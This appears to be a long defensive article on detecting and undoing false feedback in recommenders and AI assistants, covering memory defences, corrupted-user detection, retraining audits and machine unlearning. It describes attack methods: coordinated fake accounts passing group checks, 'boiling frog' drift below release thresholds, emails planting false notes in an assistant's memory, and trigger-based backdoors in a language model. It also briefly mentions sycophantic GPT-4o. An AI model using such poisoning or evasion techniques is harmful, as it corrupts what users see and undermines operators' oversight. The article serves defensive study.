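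How rare attacks are matters as much as these percentages. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are false. At the rates for ordinary attacks, the system that favours recent statements would follow about 5 false changes and miss 142 real ones. CAPTURE would follow 1 and miss 163, and the source filter would follow 2 and miss 256. Compared with the system that favours recent statements, CAPTURE would stop four more false changes but miss 21 more real ones. That tradeoff would be worthwhile for a colleague's email address, but perhaps not for a taste in music.

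### Checks outside its own benchmark

A system trained on simulated conversations might learn patterns specific to the simulator. Hossain and colleagues used a different language model to write the test conversations and ran three checks with material from other sources.

Twelve outside testers wrote 240 attacks without seeing the system or any existing attacks. CAPTURE let through 18.3% of them, a higher rate than in the main test but the lowest of the systems compared.

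The HorizonBench conversations contain no attacks, so they test only whether a system keeps up with real changes of preference. CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising its beliefs correctly, about the same as the system that favours recent statements, which scored 0.79. CAPTURE did better at resolving contradictions, scoring 0.72 against 0.58. The source filter scored 0.57 for revising beliefs and 0.50 for resolving contradictions.

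Forty people also used an assistant for two to three weeks and labelled the preferences it had extracted. Hossain and colleagues then replayed these histories with six attacks added to each. About 12% of the attacks succeeded against CAPTURE and 15% against the source filter, with wide, overlapping margins of error. The replay favoured CAPTURE somewhat, because the participants' labels supplied a correct answer to every question CAPTURE asked. None of the checks combined real histories with attacks from outsiders who knew the system, the case an operator would most want to know about.

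### What checks cost when nobody is attacking

Most feedback is honest, so a defence also needs testing without any attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on five long, harmless conversations, three times each. A phrase filter and a source check blocked nothing, but the source check could not have blocked anything because the data marked every message as the user's own. A language model that screened messages before storage blocked 0.4% of them.

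A language model that checked memories just before use dropped 2.2% of them, which affected 15% of the questions. An auditor examined 50 of these decisions and found 48 unjustified. The model received only a short note, without the original message or the question, and it checked the same note again each time the system retrieved it. The result suggests keeping the original message with each memory so that later checks can use it.

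None of the defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points.

### Comparing a user with similar users

Another test is to compare a listener's choices with those of people who used to share the same tastes. If they suddenly differ, the change of preference may be false.

*Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a bandit algorithm for many users. The algorithm starts with all users in one group and separates those whose estimated preferences differ clearly. For each user, it then compares an estimate from that user's feedback alone, which counts every reaction equally, with an estimate from the whole group's feedback, which gives less weight to reactions the algorithm was very uncertain about. It flags the user if the gap is larger than the uncertainty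 in both estimates plus an allowance for false feedback.

Counting the user's own reactions equally was essential. A simpler detector that used the down-weighted estimate for the individual as well did little better than guessing, probably because the weights hid the evidence it needed.

The algorithm can identify corrupted users only under strong assumptions. Everyone in a group must have exactly the same preferences, different groups must be clearly separate, and the total amount of false feedback must stay below a limit. If the operator doesn't know that total, Wang and colleagues suggest assuming it equals the square root of the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 completely false reactions, which a modest campaign could exceed. If the assumptions hold and there is enough feedback to form the groups correctly, the users the algorithm flags are very likely corrupted,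 but it may miss others.

In tests with 1,000 to 2,000 users, the researchers reversed the reactions of the corrupted users during the first 20,000 of a million rounds. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a corrupted user looks more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing would score 0.5. The final score was about 0.85 on simulated data, MovieLens and Amazon reviews, but only 0.63 on Yelp reviews. The score also rose slowly, reaching just 0.60 on the simulated data after 200,000 rounds, or about 200 reactions per user. The users in Yahoo's spam data averaged eight labels each over two weeks, so a detector like this would have very little data on most of them.

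Real people with similar tastes still differ, which weakens the central assumption. Toso and colleagues note that a server can't distinguish honest differences between participants from attacks. Barney, who likes mail that most people consider spam, could look corrupted just because the algorithm put him in the wrong group. *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) found that whatever distance measure and threshold a defender chooses, an attacker can construct harmful updates that pass. Judging an update by its effect on the model works only for participants who already know so much that they gain little from sharing.

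### Why a group that agrees can pass

The test checks whether a user agrees with the group, so it can fail when the attacker's accounts make up the group. Suppose honest users have a weight of 0.2 for some kind of music, false accounts have a weight of 1.0, and the detector flags any gap above 0.3. Adding one false account to 99 honest users raises the group's average only to 0.21. The false account's gap is 0.79, so the detector flags it.

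If 100 false accounts behave alike, the algorithm may put them in a group of their own. The group's average is then 1.0, every account's gap from it is zero, and the detector flags none of them. If 200 false accounts instead join a group with 100 honest users, the average becomes 0.73. The false accounts then pass with a gap of 0.27, while the detector flags the honest users, whose gap is 0.53.

*Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) found the same dependence on numbers in a recommender that groups its users. Fake users could shift a group's weights more easily when they outnumbered its real members, and when all the fake users entered the target group, the effect was confined to that group. Small groups with unusual tastes are therefore the easiest to take over. The experiments of Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack,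 because each corrupted user reversed their own preferences instead of pursuing a shared aim.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, did allow attackers to coordinate. Their algorithm never identifies the attackers. It limits their effect with robust averages, assuming that they make up less than a third of users and that all honest users want the same things. Without attackers, the feedback needed from each person keeps falling as more people join. With even a small fixed share of attackers, it eventually stops falling for any practical number of users. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the amount needed from each user lies between

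min(S, A) × α²/ε² and min(S, A) × α/ε²

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of items, α is the attackers' share and ε is the error the operator will accept. With 10 situations, 1,000 items, 1% attackers and an error of 0.005, that is somewhere between 40 and 4,000 reactions per user.

An operator can also look for accounts that agree too closely, as in the study of vote gaming in webmail. This can catch a group that passes Wang and colleagues' test, but it can also flag fans who have all just heard the same new album.

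## Auditing feedback at each batch retraining

Batch retraining allows a more thorough audit than an online update, which uses one listener's feedback and has to finish quickly. Engineers have everyone's feedback in one log and can spend hours examining it, so they may notice that a thousand accounts that each look like an ordinary enthusiast are suspicious as a group. They can also compare the finished model with the previous one before any user sees its output.

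To guard against skewed training data, Bursztein recommends contribution caps, a comparison of each new model with the previous one, and a *golden dataset*, a curated set of examples that a new model must get right before release. The seven steps below include the last two. The illustrations assume a service with a million users that retrains once a week.

### 1. Freeze the log and keep earlier versions

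The audit starts with a read-only copy of the feedback log. If the log keeps changing, two models trained an hour apart will differ for reasons unrelated to the suspect feedback. The copy should include ratings that users have since withdrawn, marked so that training skips them, because quick deletions can be evidence of an attack. Each entry should also record the account, time, device and network address, and whether the user was reacting to something the service chose to show.

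Engineers also need the earlier models, with the code, settings and random seeds that produced them, so they can repeat a training run with one thing changed. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden behaviour in AI models, recommends signing each saved model and checking its origin at every stage of development, so that nobody can swap in a corrupted copy. However, a signature can't show that the feedback used to train the model was honest.

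### 2. Look for accounts that act alike

A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A faster method is to list the accounts that rated each little-known item within the same hour, then count how often the same accounts appear together. If five songs each attract 0.1% of listeners and tastes are independent, the chance that a given listener has rated all five is one in a quadrillion. But the songs may come from one album, so an analyst also has to check whether the accounts have anything else in common, such as their sign-up dates or the rest of their listening. The clustering that exposed vote gaming in webmail is a more developed version of this search.

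People can check some of the results by hand. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning training data, starts from a few dozen examples that people have verified, and uses both the clean ones and the confirmed false ones. A defence given only clean examples must treat everything unusual as suspect, including Barney's taste in email. A classifier trained directly on so few examples would memorise them, so *SAGE* relies on similarity to the verified examples.

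This step produces a list of groups to test. Some of them will be fans or people with a real grievance.

### 3. Train with and without the suspect groups

Nelson and colleagues proposed the basic test in 2008 and called it *RONI*, short for "reject on negative impact". To judge a new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail. They trained the filter once with the new message and once without it, and counted how many more test messages it got wrong when the new message was included. They did this five times with fresh draws and averaged the results.

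On average, each dictionary attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested added more than 4.4 such errors. A threshold between these values therefore separated the two kinds of message completely.

The gap was this wide partly because the training sets were so small. One message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, whereas adding a single rating to ten million has no measurable effect. Testing ten million ratings this way would also take at least 50 million small training runs, and a modern recommender can't learn much from 20 examples.

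RONI misses focused attacks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version, tRONI, that measures only the effect on the attacker's target. The auditor has to know the target, but if they already suspect a group, they can guess it from the items that group rated. According to the same paper, an attacker who knows the test can try to keep each example's effect below the threshold.

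Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, apply the idea to groups. They divide the data by source, such as a user account or a device, and train the model with and without each source. If the model trained without a source does better on trusted data, they remove everything that source supplied. This takes one extra training run per group instead of several per example, and a group's combined effect is easier to see than a single example's.

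The method was tested on simulated devices, some of which sent only false data. The table shows the final model's accuracy when each device supplied 50 examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Devices sending false data | No defence | RONI on single examples | Test on whole groups | All false data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
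| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

The group test was much better against large attacks, but with 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because it removed honest devices. The rule removes a source if accuracy rises by any amount without it, so it could remove many honest sources by chance. When each device supplied only ten examples, a wrong removal did less harm, and the group test raised accuracy from 68.4% to 80.2% at the same level of attack. In a large service, where false accounts may be 1% of the total, the rule would need to require an accuracy gain larger than chance is likely to produce.

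An auditor can set that margin by removing random groups of examples of the same size and measuring how much accuracy varies. *TraceGuard* (2026) separates the effect of removing suspect examples from the effect of having less data and uses the same training settings and matched random seeds for every comparison. At six hours per training run, testing 20 groups one after another would take five days, so a service that retrains weekly would have to run the tests in parallel or on a sample of the log.

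In one experiment by Baracaldo and colleagues, the group test needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to removing all the false data. Their version for services with no trusted data splits each source's data in half, uses one half for training and the other for testing, and leaves the suspect source out of both when judging it.

They showed why this matters with 200 honest examples and 30 false ones. Removing the false examples from the training data alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained false examples and a model that had learned them scored higher. Removing them from both raised accuracy to 93%. The method assumes that sources act independently. If an attacker's 10,000 accounts fall into 100 groups of 100, removing one group leaves 9,900 false accounts in both the training and test data,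 so the groups from step 2 need to be fairly complete.

### Estimating influence instead of retraining

An *influence function* estimates what removing an example would do without retraining the model:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here f is the behaviour of interest, such as the score of one song, and N is the number of training examples. ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which example z pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that push into a shift in the parameters, given the rest of the data, and ∇f measures how much the shift changes f.

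Adding up these estimates for a group can give the wrong answer. Suppose a song has 1,000 honest ratings that average 0.2 and 1,000 false ratings of 1.0, so its overall average is 0.6. By the formula, removing one false rating would lower the average by 0.0002, so the 1,000 estimates add up to 0.2. But removing all the false ratings would lower the average by 0.4. The sum is too low because each estimate assumes the other 999 false ratings are still there.

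In this example, the estimates misjudge how far the parameter moves. A second error arises when the behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the parameters. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) correct for this second error by adding a term for every pair of examples in the group. They compared the estimates with real retraining on six combinations of data and model, using groups of similar examples because these are the hardest to judge. Their method ranked the groups more accurately than summing the individual estimates in all six, and raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. The models were small enough to retrain many times, so the result is less certain for a large recommender.

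The choice of f can matter even more. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on science questions. Some training examples taught it to answer incorrectly when a trigger appeared in a certain context, and the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the training examples by suspicion using several attribution methods.

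The best method was TracIn, which adds up an example's effect over several saved stages of training. It scored 0.481 when ranking examples by their effect on the model's loss on its whole response, on a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one got about 0.1. It scored 0.872 when ranking them by how much they had raised the score of the wrong answer. Removing the top 10% of examples in this second ranking cut the attack's success to about 5% and hardly changed accuracy on clean questions. The other three attribution methods never scored above 0.23. The random score implies that about a tenth of the examples were false, a far larger share than most attackers could supply.

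An auditor should therefore look for the feedback that raised a particular song's ranking or made a particular answer more likely, rather than the feedback that changed the model's average error. For an assistant, it may help to group the training data by meaning first. In one test in *Concept Influence* (2026), ordinary influence functions picked out subjects mentioned in the question, such as tax relief and cooking, while the paper's method found the harmful themes that had shaped the model's behaviour.

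Influence estimates are best used to choose which groups to test by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the real effect of removing data from language models. Attackers could also try to make their feedback look unimportant, a possibility that *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) says researchers have rarely considered.

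### 4. Run the new model beside the old one

In a *dark launch*, the service sends each live request to both the old and new models but shows users only the old model's answer. Bursztein also suggests backtesting, which replays past traffic, and A/B testing, which gives a fraction of users the new model. Only A/B testing measures how people react to the new model, but reactions from fake accounts can mislead, and OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed that honest ones can too.

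It helps to run three models at once: the old one, a new one trained on the whole log, and a new one trained without the suspect groups. If a song rises only in the model trained on the whole log, the suspect feedback is probably responsible. If it rises in both new models, either its popularity is real or step 2 missed some of the attacker's accounts. The comparison should cover each item's full rank, not just the top ten, because in one of the simulations described earlier the promoted film climbed more than a thousand places before any user saw it. The attacker's accounts also send requests, so results for long-standing, verified accounts should be counted separately.

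### Why averages miss targeted attacks

Suppose a new mail filter's error rate on mail from one small bank is 50 percentage points higher than the old filter's, and that bank accounts for 0.2% of traffic. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points (50 × 0.002). If the filter is normally right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100,000 test messages typically varies by about 0.1 points by chance (the standard error), so a drop this small would probably not hold back a release.

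The same test includes about 200 messages from the bank. If the filter's error rate on them rises from 10% to 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the change is about twelve standard errors. This change does not show up clearly in the average error rate, so engineers need to measure errors separately for each *slice* of traffic, such as one sender, artist, language or age of account.

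Checking many slices also produces false alarms. A threshold of two standard errors would flag roughly 230 of 10,000 slices by chance alone. A threshold of four would usually flag none by chance and would still catch the problem with the bank's mail. It would miss a similar problem for a sender with only five messages in the test, so engineers should collect extra test cases for small slices where a mistake would be serious.

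### Drift across many releases

An attacker can also stay below the threshold at every release. Suppose the service blocks any release that changes a record company's share of recommendations by more than 3 percentage points. An attacker who adds 2 points at each of ten releases passes every time and gains 20 points in total.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested attacks on a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic in a computer network and flags departures from it. The detector normally missed 4% of attempts to overwhelm the network with traffic. After it learned from a week of data in which the affected links carried an average of 10% more traffic, added by the attacker, it missed 24%. When the extra traffic grew by only 5% a week for three weeks, which researchers call a "boiling frog" attack,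 an attempt to overwhelm the network had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. *Antidote* (2009), by the same group, presents a defence.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far such an attack can go. The detector it studies keeps the average of past data, called the centre, and flags any point further from it than a fixed radius. The attacker keeps adding points at the edge of the accepted area, always on the same side. None raises an alarm, but each pulls the centre a little further in that direction. The table shows how far the centre moves, in radii, after i false points.

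| What the detector learns from | Movement of the centre | False points needed to move it 3 radii, if n is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All past data, starting with n points | At most ln(1 + i/n) | About 191,000 |
| A fixed memory of n points | i/n | 30,000 |
| A fixed memory, with false points limited to a share ν of new data | On average, less than ν/(1 − ν) | Impossible on average if ν is 5%, because the limit is 0.05 radii |

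On average, the attacker pushes the centre outward by ν/n with each new point, while honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)/n times the distance it has already moved. These effects balance when that distance is ν/(1 − ν), which gives the third result. This is a strong argument for contribution caps, although it assumes honest behaviour stays the same and the detector always accepts honest points. The second result shows how much forgetting helps an attacker.

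Later studies reached different conclusions about how well newer detectors resist poisoning. In *BEBP* (2018), network intrusion detectors got significantly worse after several rounds of retraining on false examples they had accepted as normal. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) argued that neural detectors for industrial plants are more robust than detectors in other fields. Ten months later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) retrained such a detector only on data that had raised no alarm, so that only gradual changes could get in. The attack still taught the detector to accept particular false readings, such as a wrong water level, without much effect on normal operation.

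These detectors evaluated new data using a model that earlier false data had already altered. An operator can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version. If the limit on the total change is 6 points, the attacker who adds 2 points at a time fails at the fourth release.

Another check, CUSUM, keeps a running total of each release's change minus a small allowance, and resets to zero if the total becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 5, the same attacker also fails at the fourth release. An attacker who adds only 0.5 points each time never sets off this alarm, but exceeds the 6-point limit at the thirteenth release. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tested its attack against both kinds of check, on models that predict the results of an agent's actions.

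Users' real tastes drift too, so legitimate changes will eventually exceed any fixed limit. The operator should then find out what caused the change before choosing a newer reference. Replacing the reference automatically every few months would let the attacker start again.

### 5. Require a golden dataset to pass

Bursztein says the golden dataset should contain both attacks and normal content and be representative of the system's work. A random sample would contain too few examples from small slices. In a set of 1,000 messages, the bank with 0.2% of traffic would have only about two. It is better to set a minimum number of examples for each important slice, and to include known attack targets and groups of users who rarely complain.

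A recommender has no single right answer, since two listeners can reasonably want different songs. Its golden dataset can consist of invented listening histories and limits on what the system recommends for them. For example, a listener who has played only jazz should get mostly jazz, and no song released this week should appear in more than 5% of the lists. An assistant needs tests of the specific behaviour that feedback might change. The model in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments kept its score on a general knowledge test after learning a false fact, and OpenAI's required checks for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy.

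Engineers should keep live feedback out of the golden dataset and keep part of the dataset secret so that attackers can't avoid the cases it covers. People also have to review the dataset regularly, because an example that was correct two years ago may now penalise a model for learning something true.

### 6. Refit each user's component from the cleaned log

So far, the audit has focused on the shared component. False feedback may also have altered individual users' weights through online updates. To check for this, engineers can refit each user's weights from the cleaned log and compare them with the live ones.

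In an earlier example, a listener skipped 20 songs of one kind, and then an attacker hijacked the account and gave 27 fake positive responses. With a starting value of 0.2 and λ at 10, the live weight is 0.51. If step 3 has removed the fake responses, the refitted weight is 0.07. A difference that large should put the listener near the top of the list for review.

Comparing listeners' weights directly can mislead engineers after the song features are retrained, because a weight's meaning depends on the feature it multiplies. For example, if retraining doubles a feature for every song and halves every listener's weight on it, the weights change but the predictions don't. Comparing predictions for a fixed set of songs is safer.

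Refitting on the complete log as well shows where a difference comes from. If the live component differs from the version refitted on the complete log, the online updates have drifted, perhaps because small approximations have added up. If the two refitted versions differ, the cause is the feedback removed in step 3. Reviewers can start with the thousand users who changed most and check whether they changed in the same direction. Unrelated changes probably come from approximation errors, but if these users all lost the same artist, they may have been victims of one attack.

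Retraining on a cleaned log that still contains false feedback will produce the same distorted component again. The running error totals that Velox keeps for each user can help find this feedback, because a listener whose predictions suddenly got worse may have had someone else's feedback mixed with their own. An assistant can similarly rebuild its notes from past conversations, leaving out material from untrusted sources.

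### 7. Release, hold or investigate

Engineers should agree on the rules before they see the results, since there is always pressure to release a model that looks better on average.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every check passes, and removing the suspect groups changes little | Release |
| One group clearly moved certain items, and the model trained without it passes every check | Release the model trained without that group, and investigate the accounts |
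| A slice or golden example fails, and nobody knows why | Hold the shared component and investigate |
| The total change from the fixed reference is over its limit | Hold until someone has explained the change |

During a hold, per-user components can keep adapting, so users still see the effect of their own feedback. Judging by the MovieLens test, the service would retain most of the benefit of retraining.

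Attackers could exploit holds by causing false alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention "red herring" attacks, which send junk data to set off so many alarms that the operator switches the system off. If its design allows, a service can reduce the damage by holding only the affected items at their old scores and releasing the rest of the model.

Investigators shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content to hide their tracks or to get innocent people penalised. It is therefore reasonable to discard suspect feedback well before there is enough evidence to punish an artist or seller.

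Services that release a new model every few hours can't complete all seven steps each time. They can run the golden dataset and slice tests automatically before each release and do the full audit nightly or weekly, but by then people will already have used several models that nobody has fully audited.

### What the audit can miss

Even with weekly retraining, a false click waits three and a half days on average before anyone audits it. Where items have fast-changing weights, it may have affected other people within minutes. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* similarly notes that when a model is monitored after training, harm may occur before anyone diagnoses the problem.

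Most of the steps also depend on clean data. If false feedback has entered the trusted set, RONI may reject honest groups and keep the attacker's. Filters that look for unusual examples don't reliably keep the set clean. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past a broad range of them. Examples that people have checked by hand are safer but expensive, and an operator will never have enough for every slice.

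Slice tests work only for slices someone has thought of. Nobody would have a test for mail about a contract that hasn't been advertised yet, although a focused attack could already be training the filter to block it. Engineers can find some unexpected slices by collecting the cases where the old and new models disagree and looking for what they have in common, but this misses changes that affect only requests nobody has made yet.

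## Removing the effects of false feedback

Once an audit has identified false feedback, the operator has to remove it from the log and undo its effect on the model. Deleting it from the log doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and if only the model is corrected, it will learn the false feedback again when it is next retrained on the log. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026) treats repairing the data and repairing the model as separate operations. How hard the model is to repair depends on which part of the model the feedback changed.

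### Subtracting feedback from one user's weights

In a system like Velox, a listener's ratings affect the weights only through two sums, FᵀF and FᵀY in the formula given earlier. To remove a rating, the system subtracts that rating's contribution from both sums and solves for the weights again. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the sums add up across separate sets of data, so this gives exactly the weights the system would have had if the rating had never been added.

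With a single feature equal to 1, the calculation needs only two numbers. The hijacked listener in the earlier example had a starting value of 0.2, a λ of 10, 20 genuine skips and 27 false positive responses:

with the false responses: (0.2 × 10 + 27) / (10 + 20 + 27) = 29/57 = 0.509

after subtracting them: (29 − 27) / (57 − 27) = 2/30 = 0.067

With many features, the system can avoid solving from scratch by running the Sherman–Morrison formula in reverse:

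(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here A is FᵀF + λI, and x holds the features of the song whose rating the system is removing. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tested this on two text-classification tasks. The weights differed from those of a full rebuild by at most about 10⁻¹².

The subtraction corrects only what the listener's own ratings contributed. If false accounts had also raised the starting value from 0.2 to 0.3, the listener's weight would be 3/30, or 0.1, until the operator corrected the starting value too. Some versions of ridge regression multiply λ by the number of ratings. In those versions, the system also has to correct that number, or the shrinkage will be too strong.

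### When subtraction is no longer exact

A forgetting factor reduces how much the system should subtract. After 14 updates at a δ of 0.95, for example, the 27 false responses would count for only about 13. Subtracting all 27 at full value would push the listener's weight too far the other way. In ridge regression, the system can still remove their effect exactly if it records when each one arrived and subtracts only what remains of it.

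In many models, the effects of false responses can't simply be subtracted, because the effect of each response depends on the weights at the time. In Gmail's Priority Inbox, the size of an update depends on how wrong the prediction was. Suppose false opens raised one of a recipient's weights by 0.6, and the recipient's own behaviour then lowered it by 0.4, only because the predictions had become too high. Subtracting 0.6 would leave the weight 0.4 too low. Lambda Learner, by Ramanath and colleagues, has a similar problem. It summarises past clicks with a curve centred on the best weights so far, and false clicks move that centre for all the honest clicks that follow.

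In these cases the system can restore a copy of the user's weights saved before the first false response and replay the honest feedback in order. One user's history is short, so this takes little computation. The method also works for a small neural network like the one Tolloso and colleagues gave each shopper. When the per-user component is a list of recent events, as at Yandex Music, the operator only has to delete the false events, and the model uses the corrected list for the next request.

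An assistant's notes are harder to repair. StateGuard reverses a risky change right after the conversation, before the assistant can use it in other notes, but an operator may not discover a false note until weeks later. If an email planted a wrong address for a colleague, the assistant may by then have copied it into a project summary and a contact list. It may also have sent messages to that address, and these would be in the history an operator uses to rebuild the notes. To find everything affected, the operator needs a record of which notes were in the model's input each time it wrote a new one.

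### Rolling back the shared component

The quickest way to repair the shared component is to restore an earlier version. Crankshaw and colleagues designed Velox to keep earlier versions partly for this purpose, and OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day.

A rollback also discards what the model has learned from genuine feedback since that version. If an attack began three weeks before anyone noticed it, the newest clean version is more than three weeks old and has no features for songs released since it was saved. If the attack began a year ago, there may be no clean version worth restoring.

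The operator can keep part of the genuine learning by restoring the earlier song features and then refitting every listener's weights to them from the cleaned log. A Velox version contains both the features and the weights. Restoring both would discard three weeks of every listener's own feedback, while restoring only the features would combine them with weights that were fitted to different features. Judging by the MovieLens test, restoring the features and refitting the weights might lose less than a third of what the model had learned from familiar songs.

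Whether to roll back to an earlier model depends on what the manipulated model is doing. In interviews for *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), senior team leaders at European companies with millions of users said that retraining a recommender can take up to a day. The operator has to decide what to show people in the meantime. If an unwanted song appears in 0.5% of playlists, it makes more sense to block the song than to give everybody a three-week-old model. An assistant that has learned to leave security checks out of programs is dangerous enough to justify an immediate rollback.

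### Retraining on the cleaned log

Retraining without the false feedback removes its effects completely if the operator has found all of it. In an earlier example, 1,000 false ratings raised the average of a song with 1,000 honest ones from 0.2 to 0.6. If the operator removes 800 of the false ratings, the average falls only to 0.33. The remaining fifth of the false ratings still produces a third of the original distortion, because each rating has more effect on the average when there are fewer ratings in total.

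Neural networks can keep even more of the effect. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the harmful effects of manipulating 1% of the training data remained after retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that unidentified poisoned examples can teach the new model the same behaviour again. Searching for more of the attacker's accounts is therefore worthwhile before a full retraining.

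*Sharded retraining* reduces the computation needed to remove an example. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) divided the training data into parts called shards and trained one model on each. The models vote on every prediction. The system also divides each shard into slices and saves a copy of the shard's model before adding each slice. To remove an example, it retrains only the model for that example's shard, starting from the last copy saved before the example was added.

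Splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made removal 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

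Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for people who want their data deleted, and explicitly excluded poisoning. Sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than about three times the number of shards. If 60 false accounts fall at random into 20 shards, on average only one shard will contain none of them, and an attack with 10,000 accounts would reach every shard. In *MUBox* (2025), removing 1,000 images from a system with five shards took 96.5% as long as full retraining, and the system was almost ten points less accurate than an ordinary model even before the removal.

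Training on the log in date order and saving copies of the model along the way may be more useful against an attack. A service that saves a copy each week can restore the last one from before the attack and continue training from there on the cleaned log. If the attack began three weeks ago, the service repeats three weeks of training instead of a year or more.

### Adjusting the model without retraining

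*Machine unlearning* means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Approximate methods adjust the finished model, and may do so by training it further on the remaining data, reversing the training on the unwanted examples, or weakening the parameters that matter most to those examples.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Each method received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None consistently came close to removing the effects of the poisoned data as well as full retraining.

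The methods worked better against indiscriminate attacks than against targeted ones. The largest indiscriminate attack poisoned 2.5% of the training images and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. The same training usually failed to remove the effects of a targeted attack, even though overall accuracy stayed high.

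Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, and in directions that clean data does little to correct. As an example of the second reason, if nearly all of a song's ratings in a recommender came from false accounts, more training on honest ratings of other songs would hardly change that song's score.

*Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a good test of unlearning in language models because a model may stop reproducing particular examples but keep the behaviour it learned from them.

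*ERASE* tested seven methods for removing the effects of spam from recommenders. The spam equaled 1% of the training data, and the methods removed it in batches of 256 spam users. No method was reliable in every case, and most were too slow or too inaccurate for a live service. SCIF, which makes a single correction based on influence functions, was the most consistent. On one set of shopping sessions, it matched the ranking quality of retraining, while the other methods either failed or lost between 21% and nearly 100% of that quality.

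Ranking quality doesn't show whether the promoted item is still getting extra recommendations. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the item's exposure, which is the share of top-ten lists that contain it, using fake users equal in number to 1% of the real ones. The table gives the results for beauty products on Amazon.

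| Repair | Difference in exposure from a retrained model (percentage points) | Ranking quality, compared with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 95.4% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 0.77 | 96.4% |
| Reversing the training on false examples | 0.07 | 2.2% |
| Both of these | 0.11 | 95.9% |
| SCIF | 1.31 | 94.7% |
| The new method | 0.08 | 96.2% |

SCIF left the promoted product with more exposure than it had before the repair. The difference was larger on toys, with 1.23 points after SCIF and 0.22 without repair.

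The new method may have suppressed the promoted product almost completely instead of returning it to the level supported by genuine feedback. The result doesn't rule this out, because the retrained model showed the product in only 0.07% of lists, and a model that never showed it would differ by just 0.07 percentage points. Such suppression would be unfair to a seller who had nothing to do with the attack.

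Removing false feedback can also worsen the ranking of similar items. The recommender in these tests produces an item's code one piece at a time, and similar items share the first piece, so lowering one item's probability can lower the others' too. Combining the two simple repairs kept 97% of ranking quality overall but only 87% for items that shared the promoted product's first piece. The new method prevents this loss by also controlling the total probability of similar items. In a related test, it took 3.7 seconds to remove the unwanted purchases of about a dozen users, while retraining took nearly five hours.

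Approximate removal has some advantages when information is missing. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method that weakens the relevant parameters removed one kind of hidden trigger when the operator had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the same method failed against other attacks. More generally, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse quickly once less than 80% of the manipulated data is known.

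*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where the training data no longer exists. Its method uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated hidden triggers, but the operator has to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

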